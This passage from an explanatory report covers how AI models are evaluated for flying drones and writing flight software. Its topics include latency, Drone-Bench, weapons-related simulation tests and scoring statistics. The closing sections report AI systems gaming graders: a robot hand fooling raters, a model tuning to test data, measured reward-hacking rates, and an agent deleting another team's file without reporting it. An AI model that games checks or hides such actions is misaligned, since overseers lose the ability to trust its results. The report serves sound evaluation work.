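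The small model's overall lead over Gemini, 11 successes to 9, could easily be chance. Its 5 to 0 lead on moving targets is stronger evidence that speed mattered. The small model also did better on still targets than it had in simulation, which its short delay doesn't readily explain. The real task may have been easier for it, because the real targets started 5 to 10 metres away, while the median distance in simulation was about 16 metres. GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which did best on moving targets in simulation, were not among the five models. The result therefore shows that a small, fast model can beat slower frontier models, but not whether it would beat the faster ones.

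A slow simulator can hide the effect of delay. The team also ran 28 episodes in Isaac Sim, where the scene was so large that one simulated second took about 11 real ones. During a four-second reply, the target moved for only about 0.4 simulated seconds. Claude Opus 5 rose from fourth place to second, and the fine-tuned model fell to 18%. The images also looked different, so the slow clock may not be the only cause of these changes. *Reflex* (2026) describes how to avoid the timing problem by measuring a policy's delay in the real world, converting it using the ratio between simulated and real time, and adding the result to the simulation.

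### One commander and four pilots

Dividing the work between models can reduce the effect of delay. In each of DroneCATS's three tasks, a group of four drones has to find a car by its licence plate, find the corridor with the right sign, or read three numbers, add them and fly down the corridor marked with the sum.

In one arrangement, a single model receives all four camera images and returns four actions at once. In the other, the model acts as a commander and writes an order for each drone every few steps, such as "go to the sign at the far left and read it", while four copies of Gemini Robotics-ER 2 fly the drones.

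All nine models without special training did better as commanders than when they flew all four drones themselves. Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 50.0% to 93.3% and Claude Opus 5 from 46.7% to 86.7%. When a frontier model flew the drones itself, each round took about 7 seconds and the drones moved about 8 times a minute, compared with 29 times a minute under a commander.

Faster movement wasn't the only reason. Without a commander, the drones moved 74 times a minute but solved only one of the ten addition tasks, compared with eight with Gemini 3.7 Flash as commander. The small fine-tuned model flew well but succeeded in only 3.3% of episodes as a commander.

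The commander also has a deadline, because each order expires after six steps and the drone then hovers until it gets a new one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 took 14 to 21 seconds per reply at medium reasoning effort, which was too slow, so the team ran them at low effort.

On real drones, the team tried the addition task six times with each of three commanders. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded five times, Claude Opus 5 three times and Qwen3.5-9B once. These flights used only two Tellos because the Wi-Fi signals of more drones interfered with each other.

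### Advice that arrives too late

Delay can matter even when the model only gives advice, as with the smart-glasses assistants described earlier. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that watch a simulated person cook, do household tasks or change phone settings. Another language model plays the person, and the software makes that person make planned mistakes, such as serving raw food. The assistant can prevent a mistake only if the person receives and accepts its warning before the action becomes irreversible.

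In the cooking and household scenes, time passes in ticks that each represent 1.2 seconds. If the assistant takes ℓ seconds to reply, its advice arrives after

d = ⌈ℓ / 1.2⌉ ticks

where the brackets mean rounding up. A reply that takes 6.5 seconds arrives six ticks later, and the person carries on working in the meantime. Zheng and colleagues ran the same 150 cooking scenarios with this measured delay and with a fixed delay of two ticks:

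| Assistant | Mean delay | Mistakes prevented, fixed / measured | Completed in time, fixed / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.5 s | 62.3% / 39.9% | 60.9% / 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.4 s | 67.0% / 43.6% | 57.1% / 31.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.6 s | 48.5% / 36.8% | 40.2% / 28.4% |
| Inkling | 9.9 s | 51.7% / 12.4% | 30.4% / 8.2% |
| Muse Glimmer | 1.5 s | 45.0% / 45.5% | 40.7% / 42.7% |

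With measured delay, a warning may reach the person after the mistake has happened. The person then has to spend time repairing it, or the task fails. Muse Glimmer was barely affected because its 1.5-second delay rounds up to two ticks, the same as the fixed delay. It moved from behind four of the five frontier models to first place.

Muse Glimmer still wasn't a good assistant. Under measured delay, only 28.5% of its replies passed the factual accuracy check, compared with 74.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The effect of delay may also differ with real people. In a study with 45 participants, people replied to 2% of the assistant's remarks within ten ticks, while the simulated users replied to 79%.

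### What to report

An evaluator should run the same episodes twice, once with the simulator waiting for the model and once with a realistic delay, and publish both results. A low score in both means the model decides badly even when it has time. A large drop with the delay, like BeliefMapNav's, means a faster model or a better division of the work could help. The report should also state how fast the simulator ran compared with real time and what the drone or robot did while waiting for the model, since a drone that hovers is safer than one that continues on its last course.

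The effect of slower hardware doesn't always show up in success rates. Lee and colleagues ran their own agent on three computers, and it succeeded in 72.2% or 72.3% of episodes on each. A second score, which also rewards finishing quickly, was 13.84 on the workstation graphics card used for the main tests but 12.73 on a Jetson Thor, a computer designed to be built into robots.

For models that run on a company's servers, the result also depends on the provider, the load, the number of images and the reasoning setting. In Embody, a reply without reasoning usually took 2 to 8 seconds for text alone and 5 to 15 seconds with one or two images. With high reasoning effort, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds and sometimes up to three minutes. An evaluator should report the slowest replies as well as the median, because the model can lose a moving target during a single long wait. Delays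 in the testing setup can also distort results, so the DroneCATS team repeated flights in which an overloaded computer had slowed the control loop.

The delay should be measured on the hardware that the finished machine will use. The team timed Cosmos3-Edge-2B on an Nvidia L40S, a graphics card for servers. A model that size would fit in the memory of a Jetson Orin NX, a computer small enough for a drone to carry, but someone would still have to measure whether it can reply in 0.6 seconds on that computer.

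## Tests in which the model writes the drone's software

In this second kind of closed-loop test, the model writes a program that flies a simulated drone. After each flight, the model reads the records, revises the program and launches again. Because it does its thinking between flights and takes no part in the flight itself, even a slow model can operate a fast drone. The test therefore measures engineering rather than piloting, which DroneCATS measured by having models choose each movement.

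### The write, fly and revise loop

The test has two feedback loops that run at different speeds. The fast one runs during the flight, when the program acts as the policy. The slow one runs between flights. If πₖ is the program used on flight k and Lₖ is the record of that flight, the language model M writes the next program from everything that has happened so far:

πₖ₊₁ = M(task, π₁, L₁, …, πₖ, Lₖ)

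The evaluator sets a launch budget, which is the number of flights the model may use.

Suppose a drone has to follow a person who walks at one metre per second. If a model chooses each movement and takes 3.5 seconds to reply, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did in DroneCATS, the person walks 3.5 metres before the drone reacts. With a program that needs 50 milliseconds per image, the person walks only 5 centimetres. The model could spend ten minutes writing that program without slowing the drone's reactions.

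Even the strongest models are still slow when they choose each movement. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds before each movement, which is too slow for most robotics tasks. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, found that when models chose a drone's every movement, it was too slow to follow anyone, and the models also flew it badly.

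A program written by the model can still respond slowly if it runs a large image-recognition network on every frame, because a drone can carry only a small computer. The simulator should therefore count the program's computing time as delay, even though it ignores the time the model spent writing the program.

A model that does well in this loop can choose existing algorithms that suit the problem, find the cause of a failure in a log, and use its remaining launches sensibly, but it may still fly the drone poorly when controlling it directly.

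Instructions can supply some of what a model would otherwise learn from failed flights. In *AeroGen*, Astu and Simmhan (2026) give a language model the exact form of every command, the flight limits and current information about the drone and its surroundings, then have it write each drone program in a single attempt. They tested the system in simulated and real environments on 20 navigation tasks and 5 missions that also required data analysis. It completed 100% of the analytical missions when given this information and 8% without it. Writing a program took less than 200 seconds and cost less than $0.50.

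An evaluator who leaves out the documentation may end up measuring how quickly a model can guess command names. Test flights are more useful for discovering things that are hard to document in advance, such as how a drone tips when it picks up a load. *Fly-by-Code* (2026) applies this approach to drones that handle objects, using coding agents that revise the drones' programs based on visual and physical feedback.

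### Why safety evaluators test drones

Anthropic chose drones partly because they are easy to buy and both professionals and hobbyists fly them. They are also dual-use, since farmers use them to raise crop yields and armies use them to attack. Software that finds and follows a person could help a rescue team after a disaster, but officials or private individuals could abuse it. The hardware doesn't have to be expensive. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes a cheap consumer drone that follows someone around a house, using programs written by widely available models.

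Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that good flight software used to be harder to get because few people could write it and their time was expensive. If models can write it, many more groups could get it, although they would still need materials and manufacturing equipment. There were signs of this when *Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025) presented a command and control platform for drones and reported that a model had written every line of its code. Burke ran the platform on a real drone in flight and on a simulated one. The project shows that a model could write such software with minimal human input, but a single success can't show how often a model would succeed.

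Anthropic also expects pressure to supervise robots less once models reliably match a competent team, because human oversight will then look like a burden. People who used coding agents at first approved nearly every action, but within months they let the agents carry out long tasks with little checking. A benchmark that tracks how close models are to reliably matching a competent team gives people time to decide where they want to keep a human in control.

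### Drone-Bench

Andon Labs based its Drone-Bench benchmark on Project Pilot, its drone work with Anthropic. Anthropic advised on the design, but Andon Labs ran the tests and has not given Anthropic access to the benchmark. The lack of access makes it harder for Anthropic to train its models on the tasks, intentionally or not.

The mission is to find a particular person in an office and follow them with a quadcopter. Andon Labs divided it into five sub-tasks and reproduced each one in software so that models could attempt them many times. In Project Fetch, the earlier robot-dog experiment, every attempt required a physical set-up.

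| Sub-task | What the model's program has to do |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a flat map of the obstacles |
| Localize | Work out the drone's position on the map from its current view |
| Navigate | Plan a route between rooms and fly it, correcting for imprecise controls |
| Detect | Find the person in the drone's video, given a reference photo |
| Follow | Keep the person in view and at a steady distance |

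Engineers already have algorithms for each of these. According to Anthropic, the hard part is understanding what the situation requires, finding suitable tools, adapting them and making them work in real time.

To set the pass mark, people at Andon Labs worked with coding agents to write a program for each sub-task. They then showed that the five programs together could complete the mission. A model passes a sub-task if its program does at least as well as theirs. Andon Labs didn't use unaided programmers because few software engineers still work that way.

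This baseline is a reasonable effort by AI experts who are not full-time roboticists. A specialist team would probably have scored higher, and the original team might too, a year later with better coding agents. A model that passes has therefore matched one team at one time, which is useful to know, but much better software is possible.

Andon Labs tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models got further on all the sub-tasks. They did best at detecting and following the person, and worst at reconstructing the office and localizing the drone. Claude Fable 5 had the best results and beat the baseline on everything except reconstruction, where the best score by mid-2026 was about 47% of the baseline.

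Those results come from the best of ten runs. On average, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three of the five sub-tasks, and across models, average performance trailed the best runs by about six months. The best run may matter most to someone who can test ten versions of a program in a simulator and keep the best, but the average is more relevant to someone who depends on the first version.

Fable 5 also did some testing without using up submissions. In one run, it estimated the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees by analysing lines on the floor in a video. In another, it built a rough top-down imitation of the environment for the Follow task and tried its program there first. The imitation differed from the real test environment but was good enough to expose some easy bugs.

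### The check on a real drone

Andon Labs then ran the entire mission on a real drone using Fable 5's programs. These programs detected and followed a person noticeably better than the baseline programs did, but they couldn't get the drone from one room to another. The faulty reconstruction caused errors in localization and navigation, and the drone flew at a wall that the program had misidentified as a doorway.

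The success of Detect and Follow in this check supports their simulated scores. The problems with Localize and Navigate show that testing sub-tasks separately can hide a weakness. Fable 5 had beaten the baseline on both in simulation, but they went wrong in the real office when they relied on the map it had made. The simulated tests presumably gave it a better map. An evaluator could find this weakness without a real drone by running the five programs in sequence in the simulator, with each one using the output of the one before.

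Anthropic predicted that the complete mission would suddenly come within reach once a model could reconstruct the office. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, soon passed that sub-task. Bloj (2026), in *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*, reported on 21 September that it was the first model to pass Drone-Bench, beating the AI-assisted human baseline on all five sub-tasks. Fable 5's failure at reconstruction therefore no longer marks the limit of what models can do. Passing the sub-tasks separately is still weaker evidence than completing the mission in a real building.

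Models have also become better at a related test. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents draw floor plans of 50 apartments, each from about 20 photographs. On a scale where random answers score 0 and a perfect plan scores 1, Gemini 4 Carbon equals the human score of 0.586. GPT-6 Astra ranks fourth among the models and Fable 5 seventh, so Astra is ahead of Fable 5 in both benchmarks. The score measures how well the connections between rooms match the real apartment. A drone also needs accurate positions, because a plan that connects the right rooms is of little use if a doorway is half a metre out of place.

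Andon Labs ran Drone-Bench only with slow drones in a single office with a few people, never outdoors or in a crowd. Because there was only one floor plan, an unusual feature of that office could determine whether a model passes Reconstruct. The results are better evidence of how quickly models are improving than of how a model would perform in an unfamiliar building.

### Whether the five sub-tasks are fair

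Scoring each part of the mission separately shows progress early. If evaluators had scored only the whole mission, every model up to Fable 5 would have failed, and the next one might have seemed to gain the ability suddenly. The separate scores showed that models could already do four of the five parts.

Dividing the mission into these five sub-tasks prescribes a particular solution. A person who has to find someone in an unfamiliar office starts walking, avoids the furniture, looks into each room and remembers where they have been, without first mapping the whole building. A program could do the same by building its map during the flight. Drone-Bench gives a model no credit for that approach, and a model that was good at it could still fail Reconstruct. A complete map made in advance is necessary only for the prescribed solution, although Anthropic calls all five sub-tasks necessary.

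Andon Labs defends its structure by saying that having the model choose every movement was too slow. This is a good reason to have models write programs, but it doesn't justify this particular division, because a program that explores as it goes would also react quickly.

By dividing the task in advance, Andon Labs also did some of the engineering for the model. It decided that the mission needed a map, a way to locate the drone on it and a detector based on a photograph. An engineer told only to "find this person and follow them" would have to make those decisions, and a model might make them badly even if it can write each part on request. Scores on the benchmark may therefore be too low for models that would plan the mission differently and too high for models that couldn't plan it themselves.

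Andon Labs would reduce both problems by adding a sixth test that gives the model the whole mission in a simulated office, lets it write any program it likes, and scores only the result. The five sub-task scores would then help explain failures but would not define success.

### A separate benchmark called DroneBench

Josh Holder, an aerospace engineer, published a different benchmark in March 2026, called DroneBench without the hyphen. Its four tasks are standard work for someone building a drone. The model has to work out how an unknown system responds to commands, estimate a drone's position and speed from infrequent measurements, write a controller that moves it from one point to another, and train a VLA to follow arrows in images. The model gets 15 to 30 attempts, depending on the task, and a time limit of seven and a half minutes to three hours. It can see the general requirements but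 not the scoring code.

Claude's success on these tasks rose from about 20% to about 60% in three months, and Claude Opus 4.6 had some success on all four. Holder ran the VLA task only once for each model because it was expensive. Holder's percentages aren't comparable with those from Drone-Bench, because the 60% is a share of engineering problems solved, whereas the 47% for Reconstruct compares a program's quality with the baseline's. Holder's benchmark also has no overall mission and no check on a real drone.

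Holder is less convinced than Anthropic that expertise was ever the main obstacle. Most of the tasks took Holder an hour or two, the necessary knowledge is well documented, and a determined attacker could have built such a system in 2022. Holder worries more about models that can adapt drones without any human. Both positions could be right if models mainly help people who would never have made the effort before. To test this, researchers would have to measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with a model than without one. Neither Holder's benchmark nor Anthropic's tests measure it.

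### How Anthropic designed its flight-software tests

Anthropic's tests, published in September 2026, give each model the whole job of writing flight software for weapons. The tests run entirely in simulation. Each model gets a written brief, some basic programming libraries and a quadcopter in an environment with wind and sensor noise. It chooses its own approach, and the simulator scores what the drone does.

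After every launch, the model receives the outcome, the flight path, a log from the motion sensors and images from the onboard camera. A human engineer would collect much the same from a test flight. The model then edits its program and flies again until the budget runs out. The three tests count the launches differently:

| Test | Launch budget | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a vehicle | 12 | Share of all launches that succeed |
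| Dropping a payload on a target | 15 | Share of flights with a median miss within 5 metres |
| Flying a route with unreliable GPS | 12, then 5 unseen flights | Final distance from the destination on the unseen flights |

In the first test, early failures lower the score, so a model has to find a working solution quickly to score well. A model that fails on its first four launches, fixes the problem and succeeds on the other eight scores 67%. Another model could get the same score with a program that works two-thirds of the time from the beginning and never improves, even though the first model ends with a much better program.

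In the third test, the model can use its 12 development flights in any way, and only the five unseen flights count toward its score. Artificial Analysis similarly gave its humanoid practice episodes before the scored ones. Unseen flights are better for measuring how well the finished software works, but counting every launch is more informative when each failure would mean losing a drone.

A model with a limited number of official flights can still test its program as much as it likes outside them. In the vehicle test, Claude Opus 5 wrote a small physics model of the drone and tested its controller there before launching. Anthropic reports that no other model did this. Opus 5 also changed its program less between launches, editing about 9% of the lines, compared with 25% for Claude Mythos Preview. Small edits make it easier to tell which change made a flight better or worse. These habits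 probably helped Opus 5 get more out of the same 12 launches, and a score based on a single attempt would not have reflected them.

### Randomised launches and graded difficulty

Each launch starts slightly differently, so a program that works in only one exact situation will soon fail. In the vehicle test, for example, the drone's starting height and distance vary. The scenarios are randomised, but every model gets the same set, which keeps the comparison fair.

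Each test also has several levels of difficulty. In the vehicle test, Anthropic varied the vehicle's movement, visibility and surroundings, which gave nine settings. In the payload test, it also varied the wind and how the payload falls. The GPS test has one setting with a reliable signal and four in which the signal fails or misleads. The models are told that this may happen, but not when or how.

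| Model | Vehicle, easiest setting | Vehicle, all nine settings | Payload, easiest setting | Payload, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 20% | nearly 100% | 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 13% | 92% | 4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 10% | nearly 100% | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 83% | almost 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0.7% | 92% | almost 0% |

Some settings separate the models better than others. On the easiest payload setting, Sonnet 5 looks as good as Mythos Preview. On the hardest, Sonnet 5 is clearly worse than Opus 5 but indistinguishable from Kimi K3. The easiest vehicle setting separates the models much better. In the GPS test, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route when the signal was reliable, and none succeeded at the hardest setting. Settings that no model can solve are still useful for measuring later models.

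The average over all settings is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on how many hard settings Anthropic included. Opus 5 scores 80% on the easiest vehicle setting but averages 20% over all nine, so a separate score for each level is more informative.

The evidence is also less precise than the table makes it look. Each model has 60 launches per vehicle setting, but these come from only five trials, and the 12 launches in each trial use versions of the same program. A mistake that the model never finds can spoil all 12. The 10-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos Preview on the easiest setting could therefore be chance. The gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is almost certainly not chance, since it is 75 points on that setting and the order is the same when all nine settings are combined.

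### Whether the scores are a floor

Anthropic argues that these results are "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked alone, without the internet, a library of complete solutions or a person to study the flight records. Anyone who seriously wanted such software would have all three. A human partner could also have helped the weaker models correct many of their mistakes. Human help would probably raise the scores in the simulator, so the argument about assistance is sound.

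Scores in the simulator are less reliable as evidence about real drones. Anthropic says that nothing can replace hardware testing for equipment that has to work reliably on a battlefield. Some of the work is easier in the simulator because the images are much simpler than real ones. Other parts are harder, because a vehicle blends into a simple simulated background more easily than into a real one, and some real drones have better cameras. Nobody can tell from the simulation alone which effect is larger. A model might do better than its simulator score if it had human help, and the software it wrote might do worse when run on a real drone.

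Anthropic gives two reasons for trusting the tests despite this. First, its threat intelligence team has already found people using models for such work, so the simulations only have to show how quickly models are improving, not that the danger exists. Second, the tests separate strong models from weak ones and still have unsolved levels, so Anthropic expects better scores to mean better results in the real world.

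The first reason is stronger because it rests on evidence from outside the simulator, although a case of misuse doesn't show how well the resulting software worked. The second shows that the tests measure some real difference between models, but part of that difference could be in how well the models adapt to this particular simulator. Running a few of the programs on a real drone, in harmless versions of the tasks such as landing on a marked spot, would test that directly. Drone-Bench included such a check, which confirmed the simulated scores for following a person but not for moving between rooms.

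## Scoring an episode and protecting the score

A simulated flight leaves a log of positions, images, commands and collisions. The evaluator needs rules for turning that log into a score, and the same flight can succeed or fail depending on the rules. Luck, a fault in the simulator or dishonest behaviour by the model can distort the score.

### Five measures of one flight

MissionBench, the drone benchmark by Navaratnarajah and colleagues, reports five measures. Here dₜ is the distance to the target after step t, T is the last step of the episode, and r is the target radius (5 metres in MissionBench).

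Success rate = successful episodes / all episodes
Oracle success rate = episodes with dₜ ≤ r at any step / all episodes
Progress = max(0, (d₀ − d_T) / d₀)
Efficiency = 1 − T / step limit
Collision rate = steps with a collision / T

The evaluator calculates the last three for each episode and then averages them.

In an invented flight with a limit of 20 steps, the drone starts 60 metres from a parked car that it has to reach. After five steps it is 4 metres away with the car in full view, but the model doesn't declare arrival. The drone flies on past the car, hits a lamp post at step 12 and is 24 metres away when the steps run out. The last column shows the same flight if the model had declared arrival at step 6.

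| Measure | Actual flight | With a declaration at step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | 1 |
| Oracle success | 1 | 1 |
| Progress | (60 − 24) / 60 = 60% | (60 − 4) / 60 = 93% |
| Efficiency | 1 − 20/20 = 0% | 1 − 6/20 = 70% |
| Collision rate | 1/20 = 5% | 0/6 = 0% |

The first two rows show that the model could reach the car but made the mistake of not stopping there. Progress alone would suggest that the drone never got much more than halfway, because the formula uses only the first and last distances.

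Several small models in DroneCATS failed to declare arrival, which may have little to do with their flying ability. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* compares nine untrained models' flights with their scores on SysBench, a text benchmark of how well models follow standing instructions. The share of arrivals that a model declared had a rank correlation of 0.95 with its SysBench score, compared with 0.62 for reaching the target at all.

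An efficiency score means little when a model fails its missions. In MissionBench, a program that moved at random scored 64.8% on efficiency, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 53.6%, and Amazon's Nova Pro scored 59.0% without completing any missions. An evaluator can avoid this by averaging efficiency over successful episodes only. The progress score has a smaller flaw, which is that it can't fall below zero. Flights that end farther away than they began therefore don't cancel out lucky ones, and the random program still scored 5.7%.

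### When success exceeds oracle success

In DroneCATS, the success rate cannot exceed the oracle success rate, because an arrival counts only if the model declares it inside the radius that defines oracle success. This limit does not hold in MissionBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had a success rate of 34.8% and an oracle success rate of 17.2%.

The difference comes from missions that need only a clear view. A drone may be able to read a sign from 8 or 10 metres away. If the model reports the text correctly, the mission succeeds wherever the drone is, but the oracle measure still requires the drone to come within 5 metres. Even the people who flew with a keyboard had an oracle success rate of 51.1%, although they completed 84.4% of the missions.

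For such tasks, the evaluator could replace the distance with the condition that matters, such as whether the sign was ever large enough in the image to read. Oracle success would once again show how often a model had what it needed but failed to use it.

### Partial credit, luck and strict graders

The progress score gives partial credit, which helps to distinguish between weak models that never succeed. GPT-5.4 scored 45.0% for progress and 2.0% for success. But a change that improves one measure can harm the other. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash smaller images, its progress rose from 68.4% to 75.3% and its success rate fell from 57.1% to 42.9%. They used only five missions, so chance could explain both changes, but another plausible explanation is that the model can fly towards a blurred car without being able to read its license plate.

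A score based only on the outcome can also reward luck. As commanders in DroneCATS's addition task, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 succeeded a total of 16 times, and each time they had given the correct sum in their orders before the drone arrived. Other commanders often reached the right corridor by chance. The evaluator could count only arrivals that came after the correct sum appeared in the orders.

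A wrong declaration of arrival doesn't end a DroneCATS episode, so a model could declare arrival after every movement and lose only time. Ending the episode at the first declaration would test the decision to stop more strictly. Alternatively, the evaluator can publish the number of false declarations beside the success rate.

Written reports need a grader that accepts different wordings of the same answer. MissionBench uses Gemini 3 Flash to compare each report with the reference answer. In a check of 150 reports, it accepted 94% of those that people had judged correct and none that they had judged wrong. Exact text matching accepted only 44% of the correct reports, because it rejected differences as small as a missing hyphen. With exact matching, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate would have fallen from 34.8% to 19.1%.

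A human baseline can show when the rules or the controls are making a task hard. A MissionBench patrol succeeds if the overlap between the drone's route and a human pilot's exceeds 0.5. To measure the overlap, Navaratnarajah and colleagues draw a band extending 20 metres to each side of each route, then divide the area the bands share by the total area they cover. People flying with a keyboard passed 88.9% of patrols, but people using the same images and typed commands as Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 16.7%, compared with the model's 33.3%.

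That doesn't show that Gemini is a better patrol pilot than a person. The test has three patrols and two people used the interface, so their 16.7% is probably one successful flight in six. The keyboard result suggests that the interface makes patrols hard to complete. Comparing a model with people using the same interface is fairer to the model, while the keyboard result shows how much a better interface might help.

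### Collisions and voided successes

MissionBench counts collisions, but they neither end an episode nor cancel a success. Gemini 3.1 Pro collided in 4.3% of its steps. It used about nine steps of a 20-step mission, so if collisions were independent, the share of flights with at least one would be

1 − 0.957⁹ ≈ 33%

The true share is probably lower, because a drone that has hit a tree often hits it again. Still, a rate per step makes collisions look rarer than they are per flight. A low rate isn't necessarily a sign of skill, since Qwen 3.5 2B never collided but didn't complete any missions.

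Separate averages don't show how many successful flights were safe. If 35% of flights succeed and 33% include a collision, the share that succeed without a collision could be anywhere from 2% to 35%. The evaluator has to calculate it flight by flight:

Safe success rate = successful episodes with no safety violation / all episodes

How the score treats collisions matters for comparisons with real drones, because a simulated drone can hit a branch, continue and read the sign, whereas the same collision could bring a real one down. But voiding every success with a violation treats brushing a leaf the same as hitting a person in the head. It is better to define violations by what the drone hit and how fast, settle the definition before testing, and publish the success rate both with and without the successes that involved violations.

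### How many episodes are enough

A success rate from a few episodes is imprecise. If the true rate is p and the n episodes are independent, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 20 episodes at a 50% success rate, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 20), or about 22 percentage points. A model that succeeds in 10 of 20 episodes could therefore have a true success rate from about 28% to 72%. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes.

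Repeating an episode reduces the margin of error less than adding a new one. In DroneCATS, each model flew the 80 single-drone episodes twice. If the two flights were independent, the margin of error for a 50% success rate would be about 8 points. If the second flight always had the same result as the first, it would be 11, as if each episode had been flown once. Episodes still need to be repeated because a model's results vary from run to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate had a standard deviation of 13.5 points over three runs of the same 30 MissionBench missions, so its 2.6-point lead over Gemini Robotics 1.6 is very weak evidence that it is the better model.

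Testing two models on identical episodes makes their comparison more precise. Suppose model A succeeds in 13 of 20 episodes and model B in 7. With unrelated episodes, this 30-point gap is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. With identical episodes, the evaluator can look only at those where the results differ. If there are six of these and A won them all, chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time between equally good models.

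The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where it gives a margin of error close to zero. A drone that completes 20 flights without a crash could still have a crash rate of 14%, because a drone with that rate would complete 20 flights without a crash about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). The evaluator needs about 300 flights without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

Evaluators should also decide in advance which simulator faults justify repeating an episode, and the criteria should not depend on whether the model succeeded. In DroneCATS, a fault left one drone stuck at its starting point, and the team flew that episode again. One replacement in 1,600 flights barely changes the score, but an evaluator who repeats only the failures that look unfair will raise it.

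### At least one success or success every time

An evaluator who runs each task k times can report the average, the chance of at least one success, or the chance that every run succeeds. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
P(success every time) = pᵏ

For ten runs, the three figures are very different:

| Average success | At least one in ten | All ten |
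|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |

The chance of at least one success is a suitable estimate of risk when someone can try repeatedly, recognize the attempt that worked and discard the rest with little loss, as with drone software in a simulator. The average success rate is a better estimate when someone will be caught after the first failed flight.

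A claim that a drone is reliable should be based on at least its average result, and often on its chance of succeeding repeatedly. A delivery company that makes ten flights a day at 90% success should expect at least one failure on about two days in three. A report also shouldn't compare one model's best result with another's average. In Drone-Bench, the average result was about six months of progress behind the best of ten runs.

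These formulas fail if some tasks are much harder than others. If a model always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest, its chance of at least one success on a random task is 50%, however often it tries. The emergency cockpit tasks described earlier show some of this effect. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 72.6% of runs. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all three runs on 38% of them, but it did so on 53.4%.

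The evaluator should therefore calculate the chance for each task and then average over tasks. With n runs of a task and c successes, the chance that k randomly chosen runs include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For three successes in ten runs and k = 5, this gives 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Putting the observed 30% into the simpler formula gives 83%, which on average underestimates the true chance.

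### Faults in the physics and the grader

Running more episodes doesn't help if the successes aren't genuine. A physics engine works in small time steps, so two objects can overlap between steps. The engine then pushes them apart, sometimes much too hard. A policy that learns to press against a wall at the right angle can use that push to gain speed that no real robot would have.

Researchers have known for decades that agents can exploit bugs in a simulator. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures that swam and walked, warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994) that evolution would find and exploit any bug that created energy from nothing, even a rounding error. In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), agents trained to play hide-and-seek learned to use faults in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area.

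The grader can be wrong even when the physics is accurate. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that people trained by comparing videos of its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a flawed benchmark task that asked for a faster program. Claude Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader measured, and tuned the program to the test data. A drone test could have the same weakness if it timed the flight but not the program's computing before take-off.

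The risk depends on the control interface. A language model that chooses one of four movements has few opportunities to find a fault in the simulated physics. If the model instead trains a policy network for hours, the network makes a huge number of attempts and may learn to exploit a fault that the language model never detected.

The evaluator can rerun successful episodes with smaller time steps or in another physics engine, and flag impossible speeds, overlapping objects and unexplained gains in energy. The scoring software should read the simulator's true state and run where the model can't change it. People should also watch some successful episodes from a second camera. These checks can still miss problems, because two engines may share the same simplifications, automatic alarms catch only the faults that someone anticipated, and human reviewers can be fooled, as the people who rated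 the robot hand were.

### How often models cheat

Some models deliberately pass a check without doing the task properly, which researchers call "reward hacking". Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models do this across 25 equally weighted scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan puts the newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. In one case, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

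That agent would pass a check of free disk space alone, just as a drone that flew through a no-fly zone would pass a check of its final position alone. The average cheating rate also hides differences between scenarios, because a model may cheat in nearly every run of one and never in another. The evaluator therefore has to look for the shortcuts available in each drone task.

Cheating can spread between agents that share records. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still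 cheated.

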